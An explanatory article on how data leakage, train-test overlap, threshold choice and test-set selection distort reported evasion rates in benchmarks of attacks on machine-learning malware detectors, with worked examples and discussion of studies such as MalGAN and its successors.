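# Data leakage and train-test overlap in malware evasion benchmarks

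## What does a malware evasion benchmark measure?

A malware evasion benchmark measures how often deliberately modified malicious programs get past a detector that caught the originals. Researchers run these benchmarks to find a detector's weak points, compare attack methods, and collect evasive files for retraining. The result is usually one percentage, the evasion rate. How to interpret it depends on which files the attack method and the detector processed before the test. If those files overlap with the test files, the experiment may have data leakage, or train-test overlap.

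### The detector and its threshold

Much of this research concerns static detectors, which judge a Windows program by its contents without running it. Feature-based detectors first convert the file into a fixed list of numbers, called features, that describe its header, the functions it imports, and statistics of its bytes and text strings. A classifier learns from many labelled files which combinations of features are associated with malware. Other detectors feed the raw bytes to a neural network. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows detectors of both designs, and a feature-based one ranked first overall.

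Either design produces a score, which is higher the more the file resembles malware. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags files that score above it as malicious. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also raises the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless programs that the detector wrongly flags. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a threshold of 0.9, at which the detector caught about 90% of malware with a false positive rate of about 1%. Even a 1% rate produces 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless files, and harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones. Operators therefore tend to set the threshold high.

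The choice of threshold directly affects the evasion rate. If a detector's threshold is 0.9, an attack that lowers a file's score to 0.85 succeeds, even though the file still looks much more like malware than benign software. With a threshold of 0.8, the same attack would fail. Ponte and colleagues list inconsistent thresholds among the reasons earlier evaluations can't be compared, and they fix a false positive rate of 1% for every detector whose design allows it.

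### Modified malware has to work

Someone attacking an image classifier can change any pixel slightly and still have a valid image. However, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *MAB-Malware* that changing one byte can break a Windows executable. They count a modification as successful only if it fools the detector and the malware still acts maliciously.

Researchers have to check whether a modified file still works, usually by running it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. Song and colleagues took 50 malware samples, applied one modification at a time, and compared each variant's behaviour with the original's. Only 93 of 253 variants (37%) behaved as before when made with the modification tools that Anderson and colleagues had released, compared with 217 of 225 (96%) when made with Song and colleagues' own rewritten tools. Song and colleagues were comparing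 a rival's software with their own, but Anderson and colleagues had already found the same problem when they ran ten randomly chosen evasive variants in a virtual machine and only eight executed properly. Ten files are too few to correct a published evasion rate, but they are enough to show that a rate measured without a functionality check includes some broken programs as successes.

### The parts of an experiment

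Six things define an evasion experiment: the detector, its training data, the attack training set, the attack test set, the action set and the query budget. The experiment by Anderson and colleagues is a simple example that includes all six.

Their detector was a gradient-boosted decision tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, trained on 100,000 malicious and benign files. The attack method was a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that tries modifications, receives a reward when the detector classifies a modified file as benign, and gradually chooses the rewarded modifications more often. The modifications available to the agent are its action set. The original malicious files that an attack method modifies are its seed samples, and the seed samples used to train it form the attack training set. The researchers trained four agents on four malware collections,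 the largest with 50,000 files from the repository VirusShare. From each collection they held back 200 files, used to train neither the detector nor the agent, as the attack test set.

The query budget is the number of times an attack may obtain a verdict from the detector. Here it has two parts that are easy to confuse. Each agent could make 50,000 modifications during training, and then at most ten on each test file. For *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues used attacks with no training phase and allowed up to 500 queries per file. A rate reached with ten queries therefore applies to a quite different attacker than one reached with 500.

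The origin of the attacked files also matters. Ponte and colleagues randomly divided about 750,000 files into 80% for training the detectors, 10% for validation (tuning and deciding when to stop training) and 10% for testing. They took the 5,000 programs they attacked from the test set, so no detector had trained on a file that it later had to recognise in modified form. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) similarly uses three disjoint sets and keeps its test set out of both training and the generation of adversarial samples.

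The detector an attack queries can also differ from the one used for the final test. Kozák and Jureček (2023), in *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate*, prepared their variants against two freely available models and then submitted them to commercial antivirus products. Their rates measure how well evasion transfers from one detector to another, which is harder than evading the detector that guided the search.

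### Which files belong in the denominator

Song and colleagues define the evasion rate as

$$R_e = \frac{N_e}{N_d}$$

where $N_e$ is the number of files that evade the detector after modification and $N_d$ the number of original files that the detector caught. Files that it missed from the start appear in neither number. Kozák and Jureček state the same rule in words, and Anderson and colleagues skip such files both in training and in testing.

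Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 malicious files and misses 20, and an attack then gets 24 of the 80 past it. The evasion rate is 24/80, or 30%. If a researcher also counts the 20 earlier misses as successes and divides by all 100 files, the rate becomes 44%, and an attack that leaves every file unchanged scores 20%.

| Case | Caught before modification | Evasive after modification | $N_e/N_d$ | Earlier misses counted as successes |
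|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modification | 80 of 100 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Attack | 80 of 100 | 24 | 30% | 44% |
| Same attack, weaker detector | 50 of 100 | 15 | 30% | 65% |

In the last row, the attack is no better than before, and the careless count is higher only because the detector has become worse. This happens easily when the malware is newer than the detector. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors that judge a program by its behaviour while it runs, guards against this by using malware close in time to the detector's training data, because a weakened detector would bias the result in the attack's favour. It also drops every sample that the detector missed, which left 2,708. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, report a different quantity, the share of malware that a detector still catches under attack. Their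 detectors did worse on newer files, partly, they say, because detection of those files was already lower before the attack.

Evasion rates are not always comparable, even when both are divided by $N_d$. Detectors that catch different files have different denominators, and the stronger detector's may include the borderline files that are easiest to push back under the threshold. Some percentages also count something other than files. During training on VirusShare samples, the agent of Anderson and colleagues found 2,085 evasive variants with its 50,000 modifications, or 4.2%. On the 200 held-out files, its evasion rate was 24%. This difference does not show that the agent did better on unseen files, because the first rate counts successes per modification and the second counts successes per file.

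### What an attack carries from one file to the next

Attack methods fall into three kinds according to what they keep after they finish with a file.

Researchers train a policy on the attack training set, then apply the rule it has learned to other files. Anderson and colleagues present this as the point of their method, because the attacker ends up with a model that can modify new malware, whereas earlier algorithms worked on a fixed population of samples.

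Per-sample search starts afresh for each file and carries nothing over from earlier ones. The attacks in *EXE-Bench* use a genetic algorithm, which generates variants of one file, scores them with the detector and builds new variants from the better ones until the queries run out. Such a method has no attack training set in the ordinary sense, although researchers may well have looked at some files when choosing its settings.

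An online learner such as MAB-Malware keeps learning while it works through the files on which researchers score it. MAB-Malware counts each option's successes and failures, favors options that have worked while still trying others, and saves material that helped one file evade detection to reuse on later ones. The last file therefore benefits from all the files before it. For this kind of attack, the training set and the test set are the same files, and the evasion rate is an average over a method that changed throughout the test. Song and colleagues ran each comparison on the two machine-learning detectors five times and averaged the results, which reduces random variation but does not remove the effect of learning from earlier files.

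The name of an algorithm does not show whether an attack searches within each file or reuses what worked on earlier files. Song and colleagues describe an earlier genetic method, by Xu and colleagues, that does both. It searches within each PDF file, and it saves successful sequences of changes to reuse on new samples.

An attack that chooses modifications at random also uses nothing learned earlier, so it is a natural baseline for measuring what learning adds. Kozák and Jureček ran one attack tool with a trained policy and with random choice, and random choice did better against the antivirus products. The policy had been trained against a different detector, so this result is weak evidence of how well it performs against the detector it was trained on.

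### Leakage in ordinary machine learning

A test set normally stands in for data that a model will process later, but leakage makes it a poor substitute. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Because the relationship does not exist in the wider population the researchers are studying, the test score is usually too high. Their survey found such errors in 17 fields, including computer security, affecting 329 papers.

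Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured how much leakage inflated accuracy in a medical case. They used recordings of brain activity from 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease and 49 people with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. As is common in that field, they cut each recording into two-second segments and trained a neural network to tell the groups apart. When they assigned segments to the training and test sets at random, the network was right 99.8% of the time. When they kept all of a person's segments in the same set, accuracy fell to 53.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The network had apparently learned to recognize each person's recordings and associate them with that person's diagnosis. Of 63 published studies that the team examined, only 17 clearly avoided putting segments from the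 same person in both sets.

Having different segments from the same people in the two sets was enough to cause this.

Kapoor and Narayanan count a relation between samples as leakage unless the claim concerns data related in the same way. Someone could therefore fairly quote the 99.8% for labeling further segments from those same 98 people, but not for diagnosing a new patient.

### Two claims behind one number

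An evasion rate can likewise support two claims. The first is that these particular files can be made to evade a particular detector. Each working variant that gets through proves this for its file, however long the attack was trained on that file beforehand. This claim may be enough for a defender who wants to know whether a detector has blind spots, or who needs evasive files for retraining.

The other claim, "this method will work on new files", is a prediction. For a learned policy, it needs held-out samples, since a rate measured on the attack's own training set tends to be too high. Per-sample search treats each new file exactly as it treated the last one, so a rate from a representative sample supports both claims, provided that nobody tuned the search on those files and that the attacker can use the full query budget again on each new file. The prediction is harder to define for an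 online learner, because one has to say whether the new files come at the start of its learning or after thousands of others.

Even a sound evasion rate on held-out files doesn't show how much of the attack's success comes from training. Anderson and colleagues also tested randomly chosen modifications on their 200 held-out VirusShare files, with the same action set and the same limit of ten modifications. The trained agent evaded the detector on 24% of the files that the detector had originally caught, and random choice on 23%, a gap of about two files. The agent was three points ahead on ransomware, 12% to 9%, and one point ahead on the other two collections. These rates are decent evidence that the modifications work on new files of the same sort, but very weak evidence that training the agent helped.

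## How does testing an attack on its own training samples raise the evasion rate?

An attack could memorize what works on each training file without learning anything general. During training, it would try modifications on each file until one got past the detector, then store that modification under the file's hash, a short string computed from the file's bytes that identifies the file. At test time, it would look up each file's hash and apply the stored modification if there was one. Otherwise, it would pick modifications at random.

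This memorising attacker evades detection with close to 100% of its own training files, failing only with those for which training found no way to evade it. It does no better than chance with new files.

Random choice can still have an evasion rate well above zero. Random modifications got up to 23% of held-out files past the detector of Anderson and colleagues. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, reports 59.4% for random choice with up to twenty queries per file. The memorising attacker would match those rates on new files without having learned anything about them. So "no better than chance" has to mean no better than random choice with the same action set and query budget.

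A trained policy can act partly like a lookup table. Anderson and colleagues' agent chose each modification using 2,350 numbers that described the file. That is usually enough detail to tell one program from another, so training may tie a modification to one particular file instead of to a property that new files share.

### Splitting the reported rate

If a test set overlaps with the attack training set, its evasion rate is a weighted average. Let $N_d$ be the number of test files that the detector caught before modification, and let $p$ be the share of them on which the attack trained. The attack succeeds on a fraction $R_{\text{seen}}$ of those files and on a fraction $R_{\text{unseen}}$ of the others. The successes add up to $pN_dR_{\text{seen}} + (1-p)N_dR_{\text{unseen}}$, and dividing by $N_d$ gives

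$$R_{\text{reported}} = p\,R_{\text{seen}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{unseen}}$$

For a claim about new files, the right number is $R_{\text{unseen}}$. Subtracting it from both sides leaves the inflation:

$$R_{\text{reported}} - R_{\text{unseen}} = p\,(R_{\text{seen}} - R_{\text{unseen}})$$

Suppose the test set has 1,000 files, all detected before modification, and the attack trained on 600 of them. It evades detection with 90% of those 600 and 40% of the other 400. That is 540 + 160 = 700 successes, so the reported evasion rate is 70%. The rate on new files is only 40%. The overlap inflates the result by 30 points, which is the share of test files used in training (0.6) times the 50-point gap between the two rates.

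Suppose a rival method reaches 55% on a clean test set. It is 15 points better on new files but appears 15 points worse when the overlap is 60%. The two methods tie at an overlap of $p = 0.3$, and any larger overlap puts the weaker one ahead.

Testing both methods on the same overlapping files doesn't make the comparison fair. If the rival also trains on the 600 files but memorises little, it might evade with 60% of them and 55% of the rest, which gives 58% overall. The first attack still leads, 70% to 58%. Equal overlap gives both methods the same $p$, but the gap between evasion rates on seen and unseen files is larger for the method that memorises more.

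Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, derives a formula of the same form for models of source code tested on data with duplicate files. He splits a measured score into an unbiased part and a duplication bias, weighted by the share of surplus copies. Across ten code collections, he expects a random 60/40 split to leave between 5.7% and 77.8% of the test files with a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, even though the people who built the collections had already tried to remove exact copies. Source code isn't malware, but these figures suggest that 60% is a plausible accidental overlap to use in an example.

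### When overlap does little

Overlap inflates the evasion rate by the share of test files the attack was trained on, multiplied by the difference between its evasion rates on seen and unseen files. Even a large overlap is therefore harmless if the attack does equally well on both. Hu and Tan (2017) report results for both kinds of file in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*. Their attack, MalGAN, trains a neural network called a generator to add features to a malware sample's feature list until a detector classifies it as benign. When the attack and the detector had separate training data, a random forest (a detector that combines many decision trees) caught 0.71% of the modified malware from MalGAN's training set and 0.80% from the test set. A single decision tree caught 2.18% and 2.11%. Mixing training files into the test set would have changed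 either detector's result by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Similar evasion rates on training and test samples don't show that MalGAN learned without memorising. Almost all the samples evaded detection, so the two rates had little room to differ. Hu and Tan also described each program by just 160 yes-or-no features. With so few features, different programs may well share a description, so some test samples may have been identical to training samples in the form MalGAN received them.

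The gap between evasion rates on seen and unseen files can also overstate memorisation. Treating the whole gap as inflation assumes that both groups would have evaded at the same rate if the attack had trained on neither. That assumption fails if the seen files were easier from the start, for example because they come from an older collection that the detector barely catches. Running random choice on both groups gives a rough check. If random choice evades with 35% of the seen files and 15% of the unseen ones, about 20 points of the attack's gap probably reflect easier files.

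### Learned policies

Overlap between training and test files weakens the main claim made for a learned policy, which is that it works on new files. McFadden and colleagues say that their policy can help malware it has never seen evade detection, and they designed their test to check this. They randomly split each training year's files in half. One half trains the policy and a surrogate, a stand-in detector that the attacker can query freely. The other half trains the target detector. The main test then uses malware from the year after the target's training data.

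Across all combinations of surrogate and target, the policy's evasion rate was 78.8%, against 59.4% for random choice. Some combinations trained the policy on files from the test year, but leaving out the shared files changed the rate by less than 0.2 points. The 19-point lead is therefore good evidence that the policy generalizes to new files.

An attack doesn't necessarily learn from every file in its training set. Anderson and colleagues gave their VirusShare agent about 49,800 training files but only 50,000 modifications in total. In each round, the agent modified one file until it evaded detection or ten modifications had failed. Since the agent found 2,085 evasive variants, it could have completed at most about 6,900 rounds, so it can't have worked on more than roughly one in seven of its training files. Testing it on a random sample of those files would have given an effective $p$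 below 0.14.

Their agent for Virut, a single malware family, had the same budget for only about 1,400 files. That allowed at least three rounds per file on average and gave the agent far more opportunity to memorise. If a paper reports only the number of training files, readers can't tell these two situations apart.

### Per-sample search

Per-sample search queries the detector about the test file itself, as an attacker would with a new piece of malware. This is therefore not leakage, though it can look like training on the test set. The search carries nothing over between files, so $R_{\text{seen}}$ and $R_{\text{unseen}}$ are equal.

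The result is legitimate as long as the researchers count all the queries. Suppose a search needs 500 queries to get one file past the detector. If the researchers save that variant and run the experiment again, they can report that it evades on the first query. But the second run only replays a stored answer, like the memorising attacker in the thought experiment, and the evasion actually took 501 queries.

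A search has a small training phase if the researchers tuned its mutation rate or stopping rule on the test files.

### Online learners

An online learner normally hasn't trained on a test file before attacking it, so it can't have memorised that file. But it keeps learning during the test, so its evasion rate depends on the order and number of the files.

An example with six files of two types shows the effect of file order. Type A files evade detection after almost any modification, while type B files evade it only when modified with material that the attack saved from an earlier success on a type A file.

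| Order of the files | What happens | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B, B, B | All six evade | 100% |
| B, A, B, A, B, A | The first B fails, the other five evade | 83% |
| B, B, B, A, A, A | All three Bs fail, all three As evade | 50% |

The files and the algorithm are the same in every row. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) points out that someone evaluating a learner on live data can't control the order in which the data arrive. But malware researchers have the whole pool in advance, so they can shuffle it, repeat the run and report how much the results vary.

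Pool size affects the measured evasion rate even when the files are shuffled. Suppose a learner evades with 20% of its first 100 files, 40% of the second 100, 60% of the third 100 and 80% of all files after that. Its measured evasion rate would be 20% on a pool of 100 files, 40% on 300, 68% on 1,000 and almost 78% on 5,000. A method that learns faster but levels off at a lower rate could score higher than this learner on a small pool but lower on a large one.

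Song and colleagues used 5,000 files against machine-learning detectors and 1,000 against antivirus products, so part of the difference in evasion rates between the two groups could come from the attack's shorter learning period against antivirus products.

The average also doesn't describe the learner at any particular moment. After 1,000 files, the learner in the example has an average of 68%, but it would evade with 80% of the next files, and a fresh copy would start again at 20%. The same problem is well known in research on learning from data streams, where the usual procedure, called prequential or test-then-train evaluation, tests the model on each new item and then lets it learn from that item. Haug (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, notes that this procedure gives a more pessimistic estimate than a separate test set because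 it includes the poor early results. *Online Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Operator Performance* (2016) similarly criticizes the average for reflecting the learner's whole history rather than its current ability.

The average therefore understates what an attacker can do after working through thousands of files, and overstates what an attacker can do when just starting. Attacks on malware detectors also differ slightly from the textbook procedure, because the attack usually gets many attempts at each file and can learn between attempts.

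All of this assumes a single pass through the pool. If the researchers run the learner over the same files twice and report the second pass, the learner has already trained on every test file, so $p$ is 1.

### Choosing the winner on the test files

An attack can benefit from the test files without training on any of them. Researchers usually train several versions of an attack. They try different hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training doesn't adjust), save checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training), and repeat runs with different random seeds. If they measure every version on the test files and publish the best result, they have used those files to build the attack.

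Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) call this biased parameter selection in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They treat it as a special case of data snooping, the use of information that would not be available in practice. They found biased parameter selection in 10% of the 30 security papers they reviewed, and some form of data snooping in 57%. The papers cover machine learning across computer security, so these percentages can't be read as rates for evasion studies.

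The size of the effect depends on how many versions compete and how many files judge them. Suppose ten versions of an attack are equally good, and each has a 40% chance of success on any file, independently of the others. On 200 test files the standard deviation of each measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

On average, the best of ten such results is about 1.5 standard deviations above the true rate, so the researchers would typically report around 45%. With 5,000 test files, they would report about 41%.

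Five points is less than direct training on the test files can add, because the test results influence only one choice, which run to report. But it is more than the one to three points by which Anderson and colleagues' trained agents beat random choice, also on test sets of 200 files. Nothing in their paper suggests that they picked the best of several runs, but doing so could easily produce a lead that small.

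The ten versions in this example were equally good, so the winner's apparent advantage was entirely luck. Real versions differ, and the one that scores best on the test files may be better. Researchers can find out by choosing a version on a separate validation set and then measuring it once on the test set. Arp and colleagues consider this strict separation sufficient for hyperparameters and thresholds. If the versions differ only in their random seed, researchers don't need to choose one. McFadden and colleagues repeat every experiment with ten seeds and report the mean with a confidence interval.

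The choice of epoch (one pass through the training data) could matter for MalGAN, because its results fluctuate from one epoch to the next. Hu and Tan handled this soundly by training it for up to 100 epochs, keeping the version with the lowest detection rate on the validation set, and then testing that version on the 20% of the data they had held back.

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, later included MalGAN in a comparison of twelve attacks. They too trained for 100 epochs. After each epoch they tested the generated samples against a black-box detector, and at the end they used the generator with the highest misclassification rate. They don't say which samples they used to choose it. They set aside 18.75% of their data for validation and 25% for testing, so they may have done the same as Hu and Tan, or they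 may have chosen on the test files.

The choice of generator could have inflated MalGAN's evasion rate on only one of Podschwadt and Takabi's two datasets, because the rate on the larger one was 0%. On the smaller one it was 77%. That dataset has 398 programs, half of them malicious, and only about 50 of the malicious ones are test files. With so few files, picking the best of 100 independent and equally good generators could turn a true rate of around 60% into a reported 77%. The real effect would almost certainly be smaller, since generators from neighbouring epochs resemble each other. Podschwadt and Takabi also chose the generator using a different detector from the victim model on which they report evasion, and lucky successes against one detector only partly carry over to another.

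Even the full 17 points wouldn't change MalGAN's rank in the paper, because the other attacks on that dataset scored either at least 96% or below 14%. The paper's description is too unclear to establish whether there was selection on test files.

### When reuse is legitimate

Testing an attack on its own training files can be justified because real attackers don't have to separate training files from test files. Someone who wants to get twenty particular programs past a particular product can train on those twenty for as long as they like, and doesn't need the method to work on any others. The test also suits a defender who cares only about a fixed set of files, since they can use the memorising attacker's table as a list of blind spots to check.

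Allamanis similarly argues that whether duplicates in source code belong in a test depends on the data the finished tool will have to handle. Duplicates distort a test of code completion because a developer doesn't retype a copied file character by character. They do belong in a test of a tool that cleans up deliberately obscured code, because that tool will keep meeting the same copied libraries.

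The same reasoning applies to evasion. If the attack has trained on a share $q$ of the files that an attacker will use, the relevant evasion rate is $qR_{\text{seen}} + (1-q)R_{\text{unseen}}$. The reported rate is correct when $p = q$. If the attacker will use only a fixed set of files that the attack has trained on, $q$ is 1 and researchers should test on the training files. For new malware, $q$ is 0.

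Testing an attack on its own training samples can show, for example, that at least 700 of 1,000 files can be made to evade a particular detector with a given action set and total number of queries. The 700 is a minimum because a failed attack doesn't prove that a file can't be made to evade the detector, and another method might succeed with some of the remaining 300. The query total must include the queries used in training. The ransomware agent of Anderson and colleagues had 50,000 modifications for about 2,400 training files, or about 21 per file. If the aim had been to get those same files past the detector, the fair comparison would have been a per-sample search with 21 modifications for each file. If that search did equally well, training a policy would have had no benefit.

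The most common legitimate use of an attack's own training samples is hardening a detector, because the goal there is to produce evasive variants. McFadden and colleagues collect every evasive variant that appears while a policy is training, including those from its early and clumsy stages, because the variety forces the detector to adapt to more than one strategy. Anderson and colleagues retrained their detector after adding the 1,543 evasive variants that their ransomware agent had found during training. They then measured the effect on held-out ransomware files, where the agent's evasion rate fell from 12% to 8%.

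## What changes when the detector's training data overlaps with the attacker's data?

Even when an attack's training and test sets don't overlap, its data can still overlap with the detector's training data. The attacker's data includes the malware to be modified, the files used to train an attack or a surrogate, and often harmless programs that supply material for the modifications. The detector is also trained on malicious and harmless files, so when researchers take everything from one collection, the same file can easily end up in both the attacker's data and the detector's training data. The effect on the evasion rate depends on what the file was used for.

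| The detector's training data overlaps with | Likely effect on the evasion rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The attack test set | Usually lower, but possibly higher | Argument, plus one measurement that had little room to show an effect |
| The training data of the attack or its surrogate | Higher | Measurement, with a small effect for MalGAN |
| Benign files that supply material for the attack | Higher | Argument |
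| Other variants of the seed samples in a robustness test | Lower, so the detector looks more robust | Argument |

### A detector that has trained on the test files

Classifiers tend to be more confident about files they trained on. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.9 and a modification lowers a file's score by 0.08. A malicious file that is new to the detector might score 0.96, drop to 0.88 and evade detection. If the detector had trained on that file, it might score 0.99 and drop only to 0.91, which is still above the threshold. The attack would then look weaker than it is against new malware.

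Overlap can raise the evasion rate if the attacker's modifications remove the patterns the detector memorised. Suppose a detector would catch 90 of 100 files without having trained on them, and an attack gets 36 of those 90 past it, an evasion rate of 40%. After training on all 100, the detector catches 96. If it recognises the six extra files only by an exact combination of features, almost any change will hide them again. The attack then succeeds on 42 of 96 files, or about 44%.

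In one of Hu and Tan's experiments, MalGAN and the detector trained on the same files. Before modification, a random forest caught 97.62% of the malware it had trained on and 95.38% of the malware in the test set, and a single decision tree caught 97.89% and 93.98%. The detectors had therefore memorised something about their training files, but their advantage on those files disappeared once MalGAN modified the malware. The random forest then caught 0.20% of the training malware and 0.19% of the test malware, and the decision tree caught 0.16% of each.

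The MalGAN result is weak evidence about other attacks. MalGAN had trained on the same files as the detector, which could have cancelled any protection the detector gained from memorizing them. It also succeeded on nearly every file, so any effect of the overlap would again have been hard to see. For an attack that succeeds on 30% or 40% of files, this overlap is still more likely to lower the evasion rate.

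Testing on the detector's training files is reasonable if the question is whether modified versions of old malware can evade the detector, since a vendor probably has the originals. A study can report the evasion rate for these files separately from the rate for malware that is new to the detector.

### Surrogates that learn from the detector's files

An attacker who can't inspect the detector can train a surrogate model, look for modifications that fool it, and then try the modified files on the detector. This works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. Models trained on the same files are likely to share more mistakes than models trained on different ones, so training the surrogate on the detector's training data should make the attack more likely to succeed.

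*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) compares an attacker who knows the trained classifier with one who knows only its features and type and does not have its training data. The second attacker collects surrogate data and, where possible, labels it with the classifier's predictions. A study that trains the surrogate model on the detector's training files gives this attacker data that the scenario rules out.

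The amount of training data an attacker shares with the detector can greatly affect the attack's success. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) includes tests on an image classifier in which the attacker knew 70% or 80% of the victim's training images. Success against the victim fell as low as 19%, which the researchers attribute to the attacker having fewer of those images. Earlier work had found success above 80% for an attacker with limited data, but that attacker had built a training set with a non-random augmentation technique. Because these results concern images, they support the direction of the effect for malware but provide little evidence of its size.

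In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023), an attacker with the target's training data did not always do better than one who could query the target. The targets were malware detectors that switch between several models. The first attacker trained surrogates on the target's training data without querying it, while the second sent the target up to 100 samples and trained surrogates on its verdicts. Rashid and Such suggest that surrogates built from the verdicts may reflect the target's behaviour more closely. Because the attackers differed in both data and query access, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing files, but it does suggest that sharing matters less when the surrogate can learn from the target's verdicts.

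*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) reports that surrogates in earlier malware studies usually have the same features as the victim detector but a smaller training set, a different model design, or both. The smaller set can still consist entirely of files from the detector's training set, so a reader needs to know how many files the two sets share, not just their sizes, to judge the overlap.

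A surrogate can also fit the target well on the attacker's training files but poorly on other files. Hu and Tan attacked a random forest with an older method that uses a surrogate's gradients to choose which features to add. The forest still detected 93.52% of the modified training malware and 90.96% of the modified test malware. They then retrained the surrogate at every step on the variants made from the whole training set. Detection of the training malware fell to 46.18%, but detection of the test malware was still 90.12%. Reporting results only for the training files would have overstated the attack's success by about 44 percentage points, on top of any advantage from sharing data with the detector.

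### MalGAN with shared and separate data

Hu and Tan tested the MalGAN attack both with and without training data shared with the detector. They downloaded 180,000 programs from a public website, about 30% of them malware, and split them in two ways. In the shared split, MalGAN and the detector trained on the same 80% of the programs. In the separate split, MalGAN trained on 40% and the detector on a different 40%. The remaining 20% formed the test set in both splits, so no program was used for both training and testing.

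MalGAN's generator learns from a surrogate trained on the detector's verdicts. Hu and Tan repeated the experiment with six detectors, the last of which combines the other five by voting. The table gives the percentage of test malware that each detector caught.

| Detector | Shared split, original malware | Shared split, modified malware | Separate split, original malware | Separate split, modified malware |
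|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38 | 0.19 | 94.95 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 92.27 | 0.00 | 91.81 | 0.01 |
| Decision tree | 93.98 | 0.16 | 91.97 | 2.11 |
| Support vector machine | 93.13 | 0.00 | 92.78 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | 94.89 | 0.00 | 94.40 | 0.00 |
| Vote | 95.64 | 0.00 | 94.45 | 0.00 |

With separate data, the random forest caught about four times as much modified malware as with shared data (about 86 programs, up from 20), and the decision tree caught about thirteen times as much (about 228, up from 17). The test set had roughly 10,800 malicious programs, so differences of that size are unlikely to come from the choice of test files. But MalGAN's training is unstable, and Hu and Tan report only one result for each combination, so another run could have produced a somewhat different gap.

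The change looks small when expressed as an evasion rate. Assuming every file the detector initially missed stayed undetected after modification, MalGAN's evasion rate without shared data fell from 99.8% to 99.2% against the random forest and from 99.8% to 97.7% against the decision tree. The drop is in the expected direction, but sharing data clearly doesn't explain MalGAN's success in this experiment.

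The effect appeared almost only for the two tree-based detectors. Hu and Tan note that the other individual detectors resemble neural networks, so MalGAN's surrogate, itself a neural network, can imitate them very accurately. That accuracy may have been enough for the attack to succeed with any reasonable training data, while shared files could still help against detectors that are harder to imitate. An attack with a less accurate surrogate might therefore lose much more effectiveness when the detector and attacker train on separate data.

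The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of overlap, because giving the detector and MalGAN separate files halves the training data for each. The detectors became slightly worse at catching unmodified malware, which should help the attack, but MalGAN should be less effective because it had fewer files to learn from. The difference of about two points for the decision tree includes both of these effects as well as the effect of separating the files.

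### What Improved MalGAN changed

In the separate split, the attacker and the detector had different files but described every program by the same 160 operating system functions that it might call. Hu and Tan defend this by arguing that an attacker can find out which kind of feature a detector uses by sending it test files. However, an attacker who knows the kind of feature may still not know the exact list. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) describes MalGAN as assuming that the attacker knows the complete feature space.

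In 2019, Kawai and colleagues objected to the attacker and the detector using the same list of functions, and proposed a version of MalGAN called Improved MalGAN. *Notes on the paper "Improved MalGAN"* explains that sharing the list unrealistically requires the attacker to know the data from which the detector learned. The objection is strongest when developers build the list from the functions that occur in the detector's training files, because the list then carries information about those files even if the attacker never sees any of them.

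*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) explains that Improved MalGAN, by Kawai and colleagues, takes the two lists from different datasets. Kawai and colleagues also thought it unrealistic for an attacker to need many malware samples, so they trained the attack on one malicious file and 44 harmless ones. The detector trained on 36,265 malicious and 26,127 harmless files. They ran it as a separate program that returned its verdicts, whereas MalGAN had loaded the detector into its own code.

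This is closer to an attacker with few resources, but it doesn't measure how much MalGAN had gained from shared data. Kawai and colleagues separated the lists, cut the malware to one sample, used a larger set of functions and redesigned the networks, so any difference from the original MalGAN could come from any of these changes. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues, 2023) likewise mentions the single sample and the separate lists together.

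Improved MalGAN reduces the overlap with the detector's training data, but it trains the attack on one malicious file and measures success on that same file. According to the reading notes, the experiment generated 200 files in each epoch and counted how many the detector classified as harmless. If 180 of the 200 were classified as harmless, that would be 90% of the variants of one program, which wouldn't show whether the method works on a second program.

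### Mal-D2GAN returns to shared data

Later work didn't always keep the separate split. *Mal-D2GAN* (Hoang, Pham and Bui, 2025) extended MalGAN with an additional detector that helps train the generator. The experiment used 20,000 samples, 70% of them malware, split 80/20 into training and test sets. The attack and the target detector "use the same training set", and the paper reports no result with separate data.

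On the test set, the eight target detectors caught between 0% and 2.38% of the malware modified by Mal-D2GAN, and between 0.43% and 61.31% of the malware modified by the original MalGAN. All the attacks in the comparison shared training data with their targets, so sharing alone can't explain the whole difference, but it could have helped some attacks more than others. Mal-D2GAN's additional detector learns to separate generated malware from benign files in the training set, and the generator learns to defeat it. The generator therefore learns to make malware resemble the same benign files the target was trained on. MalGAN also uses benign files, but only to train a surrogate on the target's verdicts. Running the attacks with training data separate from the targets' would show whether Mal-D2GAN depends more on the shared files.

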